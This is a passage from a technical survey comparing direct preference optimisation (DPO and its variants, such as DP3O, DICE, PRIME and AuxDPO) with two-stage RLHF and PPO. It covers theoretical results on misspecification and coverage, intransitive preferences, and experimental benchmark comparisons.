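### Distilling probabilities

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ask whether an offline method can get the benefit of a separate reward model without generating any answers. Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. It then goes back to the same pairs and computes p̂, the probability that the reward model gives to each labelled choice. The policy trains on a target that mixes this probability with the label:

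t = α + (1 − α) p̂

L = −t log σ(βh) − (1 − t) log σ(−βh)

As before, h is the gap between the two log-ratios. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose the labeller chose A but the reward model gives A only a 60% chance of winning. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.8, and with β = 0.1 the loss is smallest at about h = 14. With α = 0 the minimum is at about h = 4. Conservative DPO also has a target below 1, but it uses the same target for every pair.

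The main experiment used 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's public dialogue data and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers used a larger "gold" reward model to label preferences and evaluate the finished policies. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen answers. The third and fourth columns show results with some of the labels flipped at random.

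| Method | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Conservative DPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 0.91 |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. With correct labels, DP3O scores 4.7 points lower, a gap about half the size of iterative DPO's lead over DPO, and takes 42% less time than iterative DPO. The ranking changes when the labels are noisy. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO produced a policy that won only 17% of comparisons with the model it started from. Iterative DPO picks a definite winner for each pair of responses, even when the reward model's prediction is uncertain, and trains on the results for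 three rounds. DP3O keeps the uncertain prediction as a probability near one half, so the pair has little effect on training.

DP3O's advantage over DPO is surprising because the reward model learns from the same pairs and can't add information to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a scalar reward model fits the preferences more easily than a policy does. To test this, they took the probabilities from a policy-defined reward instead, and the trained policy got worse. However, the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which suits a reward model that assumes the same formula. In a smaller test without that match, the scalar model still led to a better policy than two chat-model judges did.

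The gains were smaller on public data. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O scored 17.6% with Mistral 7B, about 2.5 points above DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, about 1 point above DPO. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for DPO and most other methods from Meng and colleagues' comparison, but left out methods that average over length, such as SimPO, which had scored higher in that comparison.

### The policy labels its own answers

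A policy trained with DPO can score any answer, so it can replace the judge in the iterative loop. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* calls this approach DICE. The DPO-trained policy generates answers, the developer scores each one with β log(π/π_ref), and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers for another round of DPO. DICE also corrects the scores for length and mixes the original preference pairs into the new training data.

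DICE differs from "self-rewarding" training, in which the policy acts as a judge and writes a score for each of its own answers. DICE needs no written judgement and no network beyond the policy and the reference. It brings back training on fresh answers, but it has to generate them.

DICE adds no new human judgements, so any improvement has to come from preferences the policy has already learned. Suppose the policy's own rewards give response A a 67% chance of beating response B. Training on that 67% as a soft label, with the same reference policy, would change nothing because the loss would already be at its minimum. DICE instead records A as the winner, so DPO pushes the 67% towards 100%. This strengthens the policy's existing preferences, including the mistaken ones, which is presumably why the original pairs are worth keeping in the training data.

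Zhang and colleagues ran the iterative loop with each kind of reward as the labeller. The final policy's average win rate was 66.8% with the policy-defined reward, 3.5 points above offline DPO, and 72.7% with a separate reward model. Using the separate model's probabilities as soft labels raised the win rate to 74.3%. With ordinary labels, the improvement over offline DPO from self-labelling was a little over a third of the improvement from using the separate model in this experiment.

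### Choosing training pairs by their reward gap

Researchers can also use the policy-defined reward to select existing pairs for training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a model already trained with DPO to compute r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) for every pair in a dataset. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. In their main experiments, the model that computed the gaps was a policy from Dong and colleagues' iterative recipe.

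Their argument for keeping pairs with small gaps is based on the weight in DPO's gradient, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and shrinks as the gap grows. A pair that the selector finds easy would therefore hardly change the selector. This argument covers gaps of zero or more, but the ranking starts with the most negative gaps, so the first pairs kept are those where the selector disagrees with the label. Some of these will be hard cases and others labelling mistakes. The argument also concerns the selector's gradient, whereas the model in training starts with a gap of zero on every pair. The selection works for that model only if both models find the same pairs difficult.

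It seems to work fairly well for DPO. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on four datasets.

| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about a point every time. But much of the saving would be possible without selection, because a random tenth of the data scored at most 1.3 points below the full set and sometimes beat it.

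The same selection was less successful for training separate reward models. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, training on all the data gave a higher total score than training on the selected pairs for three of the four datasets. With Skywork, selection reduced accuracy on reasoning from 84% to 61%. Selection also first requires four network passes per pair, because each of the two answers goes through two models, although a developer can reuse the results for later training runs.

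### Token scores as step rewards

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

r̂(x, y) = Σₜ β log(π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A reward defined by the policy gives every token its own score, and the scores within one line of a proof add up to a score for that line. A scalar reward model computes one score from the hidden state after the last token, and its loss doesn't constrain what the head would output at earlier tokens. The model therefore provides no basis for dividing that score among the tokens.

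The token scores also have a precise meaning. Add them up over the first t tokens, and the total equals

β log E[exp(r̂(x, y) / β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the answer. (This follows because the average of π/π_ref over the remaining tokens is 1 when the reference policy generates them.) The running total is therefore a forecast of the final reward, and each token's score is the change in that forecast. In PPO, the value model has to learn such a forecast separately. The formula holds for any policy, however badly trained, so the forecast is only as accurate as the reward of the whole answer. When β is small it depends mostly on the best possible endings, and may look too kindly on a step that rarely leads to one.

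Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use these scores for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, or PRIME. Taking the scores from the policy in training would achieve nothing, since every policy is already optimal for its own policy-defined reward. PRIME therefore computes them with a second language model, which begins as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned one:

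1. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. The second model and a frozen reference model give each token a score, β times the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two.
3. The second model trains on the marks, so that the total score rises for right solutions and falls for wrong ones.
4. The policy trains on the token scores together with the marks, using a leave-one-out baseline and PPO's clipping.

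PRIME's reward has the same form as DPO's, but it comes from a model separate from the policy. PRIME can assign credit to individual steps without anyone labelling them, which avoids the main expense of an ordinary process reward model. However, it brings back most of the components that DPO removed, including a scoring network that is itself a full language model. It also learns from whether answers are correct, so the basic version needs tasks that a program can check.

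A reward that sums token scores is easier to overfit than one that a model outputs as a single number. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on randomly assigned preference labels, starting from the same model with 1.4 billion parameters. After three passes through the data, the scalar model's loss was still close to that of guessing, while DPO had memorised the labels almost perfectly. The scalar head had about 2,000 weights, and the policy's output layer had about 103 million. PRIME keeps training its scorer on new solutions, which leaves less opportunity to memorise old ones, but the scorer has the same flexible form as DPO's reward.

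## What the theory proves about when the two agree

Basic DPO and a separate reward model can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. Two-stage RLHF then uses much more computation to train a policy against the reward model, although this second stage involves no new human judgements. Researchers have proved that the extra stage changes nothing under some conditions and makes the policy better or worse under others.

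The results depend on what the networks can represent. A model class is the set of functions a network can produce with some setting of its parameters. The reward class contains every reward function the separate reward model could learn, and the policy class contains every policy the language model could learn. A model is misspecified if its class leaves out the function it is meant to learn.

### Conditions for identical policies

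*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward class contains exactly the rewards that the policy class can define.

The proof starts from the fact that both methods minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs, one by searching the reward class and the other by searching the policy-defined rewards. If the two sets contain the same functions and only one function minimises the loss, both methods find the same reward.

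The reinforcement-learning stage then searches the policy class for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ideal policy for that reward. Every policy is optimal for its own policy-defined reward, so the ideal policy here is the one DPO already found. That policy is in the class, so the reinforcement-learning stage returns it unchanged.

The argument needs these assumptions:

- The two classes contain the same rewards.
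- Both methods use the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss.
- Every stage of training finds the exact optimum.
- Only one reward fits best. If several fit equally well, the two methods share the same set of solutions, but a particular run of each may end at a different one.
- The policy class contains the policy that would minimise the DPO loss among all possible policies. A simpler version of the theorem, with a bonus for varied answers in place of the KL penalty, does without this assumption.

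The theorem holds even if the dataset is small, the labels are inaccurate, or people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If both methods are trained on the same 100 noisy pairs, they fit the same noise and make the same mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues relate this to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Processing a dataset can't add information about whatever produced it, so neither a reward model nor its scores for new answers can add information about preferences beyond what the pairs contain. In their experiments, however, training on fresh answers beat offline DPO even when the reward model and the policy had almost the same architecture, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

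### When one model is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that both model classes are rich enough. It assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation for each method, so any remaining difference comes from the model classes. It measures a policy by its value, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

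| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Either can be better |

A small example explains the second row. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, the reference policy gives all three the same probability, and β = 1. In every policy in the class, the log-probability of C is midway between those of A and B, which differ by at most 4. The policy can therefore make C less likely only by strongly favouring A over B, or B over A.

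Almost everyone prefers answers A and B to answer C, and people are evenly split between A and B. Raising A above C pushes B below C, and raising B above C pushes A below C, so either change contradicts one of the preferences. The best compromise for DPO is to leave all three answers equally likely, which means the model keeps giving C, the bad answer, a third of the time.

Two-stage RLHF learns the correct rewards and then looks for the policy with the highest value. That policy gives A about 86.7% of the probability, B 1.6% and C 11.7%, or the same with A and B swapped. It doesn't reflect the tie between A and B, but its value is about 9.9, compared with 8.0 for the uniform policy.

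Online DPO doesn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues let it draw new pairs from the current policy and label them with the true preferences. They also tried PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO closer to the KL-regularised objective. For some pairs, PILAF draws both answers from the current policy. For the others, it draws one answer from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version closer to the reference. Online DPO with PILAF still ends at the uniform policy in this example.

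In the third row, the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can be any distribution, but the reward of C must lie midway between the rewards of A and B. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the reinforcement-learning stage cannot improve the policy and the value stays at 8.0. DPO can fit the preferences exactly and reaches the best possible policy, with a value of about 11.6.

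### When both are too limited

Both methods return the best policy in the policy class for the reward they have learned. If neither the policy class nor the reward model class is rich enough, which method does better depends on which learned reward is better for choosing a policy.

If the two classes match, two-stage RLHF and offline DPO learn the same rewards and perform equally well, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. Online DPO can then beat both. Shi and colleagues prove this by changing the rewards in the example to 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, and applying the restriction to both models. The comparisons between B and C keep two-stage RLHF and offline DPO from favouring A more than moderately, and both reach a value of about 15.6. As online DPO's policy improves, it produces B less often, so those comparisons become rarer and have less effect. Its final value is about 20.3.

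The comparison gives online DPO one advantage, which is that it receives true preference labels for its new answers, while the reward model in two-stage RLHF learns only from the reference policy's answers. A developer could get this advantage only by having people label answers throughout training or by finding a judge with the same preferences. The proof doesn't cover two-stage RLHF with a reward model that also trains on the new labels.

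If the reward and policy classes don't match, neither method is consistently better, and even the one with the richer class can do worse. In one of the paper's constructions, the reward model can represent only one reward function, which is wrong, yet the resulting policy has a value of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO's, because the wrong reward happens to make the worst answer less likely. In another, a larger reward class allows a more accurate reward but leads to a worse policy, because the policy class contains only extreme policies and the more accurate reward selects a more extreme one.

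Shi and colleagues checked these results with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and linear head. They compared two-stage RLHF with online DPO, running each experiment three times. Two-stage RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, online DPO again did better, which they attribute to the reward model being more limited than the policy.

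These runs confirm that the effects can appear in a real language model, but the researchers created the weaknesses themselves. In the runs with a strong reward, two-stage RLHF also used the true reward directly instead of learning one from preferences.

Another experiment tested the case where neither model is too weak. Theory predicts that online DPO's loss approximates the KL-regularised objective well for small rewards and less well for large ones. As the reward scale rose from 0.4 to 4, two-stage RLHF gained a clear advantage.

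### Why the policy has the harder target

It would help to know which model is more likely to be the weak one. Shi and colleagues argue that it is the policy, if the two are the same size. A reward model judges a finished answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to take account of how the answer is likely to continue. Its target is a value for each token, q. For the last token, q is the reward of the whole answer. For an earlier token,

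q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token) / β)]

where the average is over the next tokens that the reference policy might choose. The best policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(q/β) and rescales. The running total of DPO's token scores, which PRIME uses to reward individual steps, is a forecast of the same kind.

Suppose every answer has two tokens and β = 1. The first token is a or b, with equal probability under the reference policy. The reward is 1 if the second token is x and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives x a probability of 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b. The values of the first tokens are then

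q(a) = log(0.9e + 0.1) ≈ 0.93

q(b) = log(0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.16

The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but the best policy still raises the probability of *a* from 50% to about 68%, because *a* usually leads to *x*. The table gives the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference policy for each token.

| Answer | Reward | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, x | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
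| b, x | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| a, other | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| b, other | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The totals differ by exactly 1 depending on whether the answer contains x, just as the rewards do. A reward model only has to detect x, but a DPO policy has to get every token score right to produce the same totals. Those scores depend on how often the reference policy follows a and b with x. If x were equally likely after both, the best policy would leave the first token's probabilities unchanged. So a different reference policy can change the DPO policy's target even when people's preferences stay the same.

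The policy in two-stage RLHF also has to learn these token values. But it learns them from as many scored answers as the developer can generate, while a DPO policy has to learn them from the preference pairs.

Swamy and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing how hard it is to check an answer and to produce one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They suggest that a neural network can learn a simple reward from fewer examples than a complicated policy, even with the same architecture. Two-stage RLHF would then have an easier search, because it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

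DPO would provably find the same policy if its search were limited in the same way, again assuming that the classes contain the necessary functions. In practice, nobody knows how to impose this limit except by fitting a simple reward first. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, or when answers are so short that there is little to plan. It remains a hypothesis about how networks learn, and the theorem only shows what would follow if it were true.

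### The cost when data are limited

Shi and colleagues prove that the harder target can make DPO need more data, even when both classes contain the correct solution. Their proof uses an artificial task with two-token answers, where the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features. For the first token, only k of the d features have a non-zero weight, so the reward is k-sparse. A developer who knows that most weights are zero can estimate the non-zero ones from fewer examples.

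The DPO policy can't use this shortcut. Its target for the first token is the sparse reward plus the value of what is likely to come next, and in this task the second part depends on many features. With n preference pairs, the average squared error in the predicted reward differences shrinks at these rates:

| Method | Error, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Reward model, limited to k non-zero weights | k log d / n |
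| Reward model, with a penalty on large weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO | d / n |

If d is 1,000 and k is 10, then k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data as the first method. This assumes equal constant factors, which the proof doesn't establish.

Real reward models may be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a study that found effective reward models using 4.2% to 7.5% of their weights. With 1,000 features, the advantage would be only a factor of about 2 to 3.5, small enough for the unknown constants to cancel it.

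The method in the first row is also hard to use, because finding the best k weights can mean searching a huge number of combinations. The second method is fast, but its guarantee is weaker. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do no better than d/n when n is at least about d². With that much data, the fast method's bound of √(k log d / n) is larger than d/n, so only the slow method has a proven advantage in reward accuracy, though the fast one may do better than its guarantee.

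The task is specialised. In the training data, the second token always repeats the first, and the researchers chose the features so that the second token's value would break the sparsity. They also fix the weights for the second token in advance. They say the theorem doesn't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold. If the reward and the policy's scores were both weighted sums over the whole answer, the two methods would have the same target and need the same amount of data.

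Their second set of GPT-2 checks supports the general prediction without relying on these details. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, using one set of labels that marked the better answer and another that marked the safer one. With both kinds of label, the separate reward model learned the preferences better when data were scarce. Every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs, so the difference doesn't seem to come from DPO failing to train.

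### DPO as a misspecified estimator

In Shi and colleagues' first example, DPO fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, from October 2025, argues that this example relies on a perfectly symmetrical reward, and gives another in which DPO makes the policy worse. The paper proves that DPO selects the policy-defined reward closest to the true one, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the class of policy-defined rewards contains the true reward. Otherwise, a different mixture of pairs can produce a different policy, even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate preference rates.

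The example again has three answers, now with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has a single parameter θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. The results below use β = 1.

| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
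| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the third row, DPO correctly learns that people prefer A to C. It can represent this preference only by raising θ, which makes B, the best answer, much less likely. There are too few comparisons involving B to prevent this. A reward model that scores each answer separately would learn all three rewards from the same data, as long as every pair appears sometimes.

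The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss. They let the fitted reward leave the set of rewards that the policy can define, but only in directions that wouldn't affect the policy under two-stage RLHF when β is large. Near the reference policy, the policy in the example can only shift probability between A and B, so only the difference between their rewards affects θ. AuxDPO can therefore add any amount to the reward of C, and equal amounts to the rewards of A and B. It then fits all three preferences exactly and sets θ to −0.5/β, whatever the mixture of pairs. Two-stage RLHF gives the same result for large β.

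AuxDPO matches two-stage RLHF only locally, so the theory supports it best when the policy stays close to the reference. At β = 1, two-stage RLHF sets θ to about −1, while AuxDPO would still set it to −0.5. In the paper's tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO.

### Coverage

The misspecification examples assume that the data include every pair of answers. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and *The Importance of Online Data* gives conditions under which that is enough. Raheja and Pochhi state the main condition as a limit on

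E[π(y) / μ(y)]

where the average is over the answers of a policy π, and μ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Global coverage means that this average is at most some constant C for every possible policy. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the average is 1/μ(y), so every answer must have a probability of at least 1/C in the data. With about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, C would have to be at least 10⁴⁷⁰. No realistic dataset meets this condition with a useful value of C.

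Partial coverage requires the limit to hold only for the best policy. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary of the theorem, DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

They explain the difference by saying that online methods can explore answers missing from the data. This explains only part of it, because a reward model trained on the same data may misjudge those answers. The KL penalty provides a firmer reason, because it limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy, and DPO's loss does not. Suppose the reward model's scores for a prompt always lie within a range of 2, and β = 1. No policy can gain more than 2 in reward over the reference policy, so a KL divergence above 2 would bring a penalty larger than the gain. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty therefore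 has a KL divergence of at most 2, however badly the reward model misjudges unseen answers.

This result is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' theorem, which holds regardless of coverage. The theorem assumes that the reward class and the policy-defined rewards are the same set, but the limit on the scores excludes some rewards that a policy can define, such as a very large reward for an unseen answer.

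*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* questions how much the coverage proof shows about DPO in practice. The proof finds a policy that is far from the reference policy even though its implied reward is nearly correct, but it doesn't show that DPO training would produce that policy. DPO can also fail with good coverage. In the example above, it lowered the expected reward even though the reference policy covered all three answers equally.

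Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) addresses poor coverage by adding a KL penalty, measured on answers the policy generates during training, to the DPO loss on the fixed pairs. It needs no reward model or new labels. Swamy and colleagues report that adding such a penalty doesn't completely close the gap with online methods, so they think coverage explains only part of the gap.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

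Some preferences are a problem for both methods. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of a group can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, even when each person's preferences are consistent. To match these majorities, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). No three numbers can do this, so a larger network or more data wouldn't help.

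If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. Uneven data produce a ranking that the group doesn't hold. If A and B appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A about 0.59 above B, with C halfway between them. The group prefers B to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above B. If the data mostly compared C with A, C would come first. Two-stage RLHF and DPO both have this problem because both use the Bradley–Terry model.

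Swamy and colleagues suggest replacing the reward model with one that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each separately. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, a method that suits such a model and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In this example, a policy that always answers A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time meets the condition, because it wins half of its comparisons with any of the three answers.

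### What proofs about simplified models can establish

Shi and colleagues' three-answer case is a counterexample to the claim that DPO always matches two-stage RLHF, and their reversed case is a counterexample to the claim that a separate reward model is always safer. The proofs also suggest a test for developers. If a DPO policy changes substantially when it is trained on the same kinds of pairs in different proportions, misspecification is one possible cause.

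A counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. The constructed policies have one adjustable parameter, while a language model has billions and can easily separate A from B and C. The model may still be unable to represent the best policy for every prompt at once, but nobody can check this directly, because computing the best policy would require the true reward and a sum over all possible answers. Developers therefore can't tell which case in the table of model classes applies to them.

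Most of the misspecification results also assume perfect optimisation, so they can miss the largest practical difference between the methods. Shi and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment as evidence that DPO does better when the reward model is weak. But DPO beat PPO even when PPO was trained on the true scores, which couldn't have happened with perfect optimisation.

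## Experiments comparing the trained policies

Researchers have also compared the two approaches by training policies with each. They usually compare PPO with offline DPO, which differ in three ways: PPO learns from a separate reward model's scores, trains on answers newly sampled from the policy, and uses a different optimiser. Any of these could explain a better result from PPO. Experiments that include online or iterative DPO change fewer things at a time.

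### PPO against DPO in 2024

By early 2024 ChatGPT and Claude had made reinforcement learning against a reward model famous, while many of the best academic benchmark results came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues tried to explain this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B with each method on Anthropic's public dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare the answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties for the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

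The researchers also scored the policies with a reward model that was not used in training. DPO averaged 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. By this measure, training on fresh answers, as iterative DPO does, closed more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, but only about a third when GPT-4 was the judge.

Their next experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model, fine-tuned on general instructions, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO to 55.4%. The dataset's answers were unlike the starting model's, and DPO improved as the researchers reduced this mismatch. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers before applying DPO, it reached 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

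In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23% even though that answer was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of these errors on the policy, as the theory of coverage would predict.

PPO had its clearest lead in programming, where test cases can replace a learned reward. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO raised the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. Both methods used the same tests, so errors in a reward model can't explain the difference. But their training data differed, because PPO learned from its own programs throughout, whereas iterative DPO used the dataset's correct program whenever all five of the model's attempts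 at a problem had failed.

On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, offline DPO reduced the share of test problems the model could solve from 15.2% to zero. The trained policy wrote meaningless fragments of code. This looks like a failed training run, so it is poor evidence about how well DPO performs when training works.

### Equal labels, and the size of other effects

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on the same labelled pairs. They tuned both DPO and PPO in pilot runs and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill. The starting model scored 56.8.

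| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, perhaps because its policies more often wrote out their reasoning before answering. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it was 12.1 points ahead. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer.

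The choice of data mattered much more. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across these five datasets, and by 9.5 points across all 14 that Ivison and colleagues tried.

Better reward models did little to improve the trained policies. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, increased the gain with best-of-16 sampling from 5.8 points to 10.3. But PPO training against it raised the policy's average score by only 0.6 points, mostly through improvement in grade-school maths. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse.

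PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, which helped when the goal was narrow. With the larger reward model and prompts from a maths benchmark's training set, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mixture didn't improve the overall average, and in a run with Llama 3 8B it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

### How PPO's settings affect the result

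Xu and colleagues' PPO did best in programming only after they had put considerable work into its implementation. The table shows the 34-billion-parameter model's results on introductory problems as they added each improvement.

| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With advantages rescaled in each batch | 38.1% |
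| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly moving reference policy as well | 44.4% |

Basic PPO would have scored far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. The last improvement to PPO also loosens the KL penalty, as updating the reference policy does in iterative DPO. These choices mattered less in dialogue, where even basic PPO, with an average reward of 0.706, beat both versions of DPO.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's small advantage over DPO depended on training with answers from a nearly current policy. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so they tried generating 512 at once instead of 64. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but the later updates on each batch used answers from a slightly older version of the policy. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO on the same dataset.

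The set-up that scored 61.7 is the same one that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. This half-point difference makes any single PPO lead of that size hard to trust, though PPO's wins on all five datasets are more persuasive. A full PPO run took about three days, plus ten hours to train the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO.

### Fresh answers with the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both offline and online training so that the two would not differ in optimiser. Offline IPO trained the policy directly on a set of preference pairs. For online IPO, they first trained a preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs sampled from the current policy. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters. In place of people, a model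 with 11 billion parameters labelled the original pairs and judged the finished policies.

On all four datasets, online training generally produced better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were also better. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers searched over settings for offline training but used a single configuration for online training that earlier work had tuned on summarisation, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues used the same optimiser for both kinds of training and also found an advantage for fresh answers.

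The online policy still had both a separate preference model and newly generated answers, so Tang and colleagues tried to examine the two separately. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, along with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run's results, but random order improved little on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the policy came much closer to the online result.

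The shuffled data contained the same answers and labels as the online run, so neither broader coverage nor the judge's labels could explain most of the gap. The order mattered because it matched each answer to the policy that produced it. Slight shuffling did no harm, which helps explain why iterative DPO can work with batches that are slightly out of date.

The researchers also tried offline training on better answers. They sampled pairs from policies at the end of online training and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Training on these pairs barely improved the starting model, even though the policies that generated them were far better. Pairs close to what the starting model would generate worked better. Xu and colleagues' safety experiment fits this pattern, since DPO improved when they first trained the model on answers from the dataset.

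In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) studied fresh answers and losses that lower the probability of bad ones. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, they found that both are important when the best answers are far from those the starting model tends to give and the preference data are skewed. This would explain why fresh answers help more on some tasks than on others. If the starting model already gives good answers often, a fixed dataset can cover most of what the policy needs to learn.

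### What a separate judge adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that fresh answers explain only part of the gap and that earlier studies neglected the quality of the judge. Their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, some described earlier, allow the two factors to be examined separately. The figures are average win rates.

| | No separate judge | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
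| Fresh answers | 66.8% (iterative DPO with the policy's own labels) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

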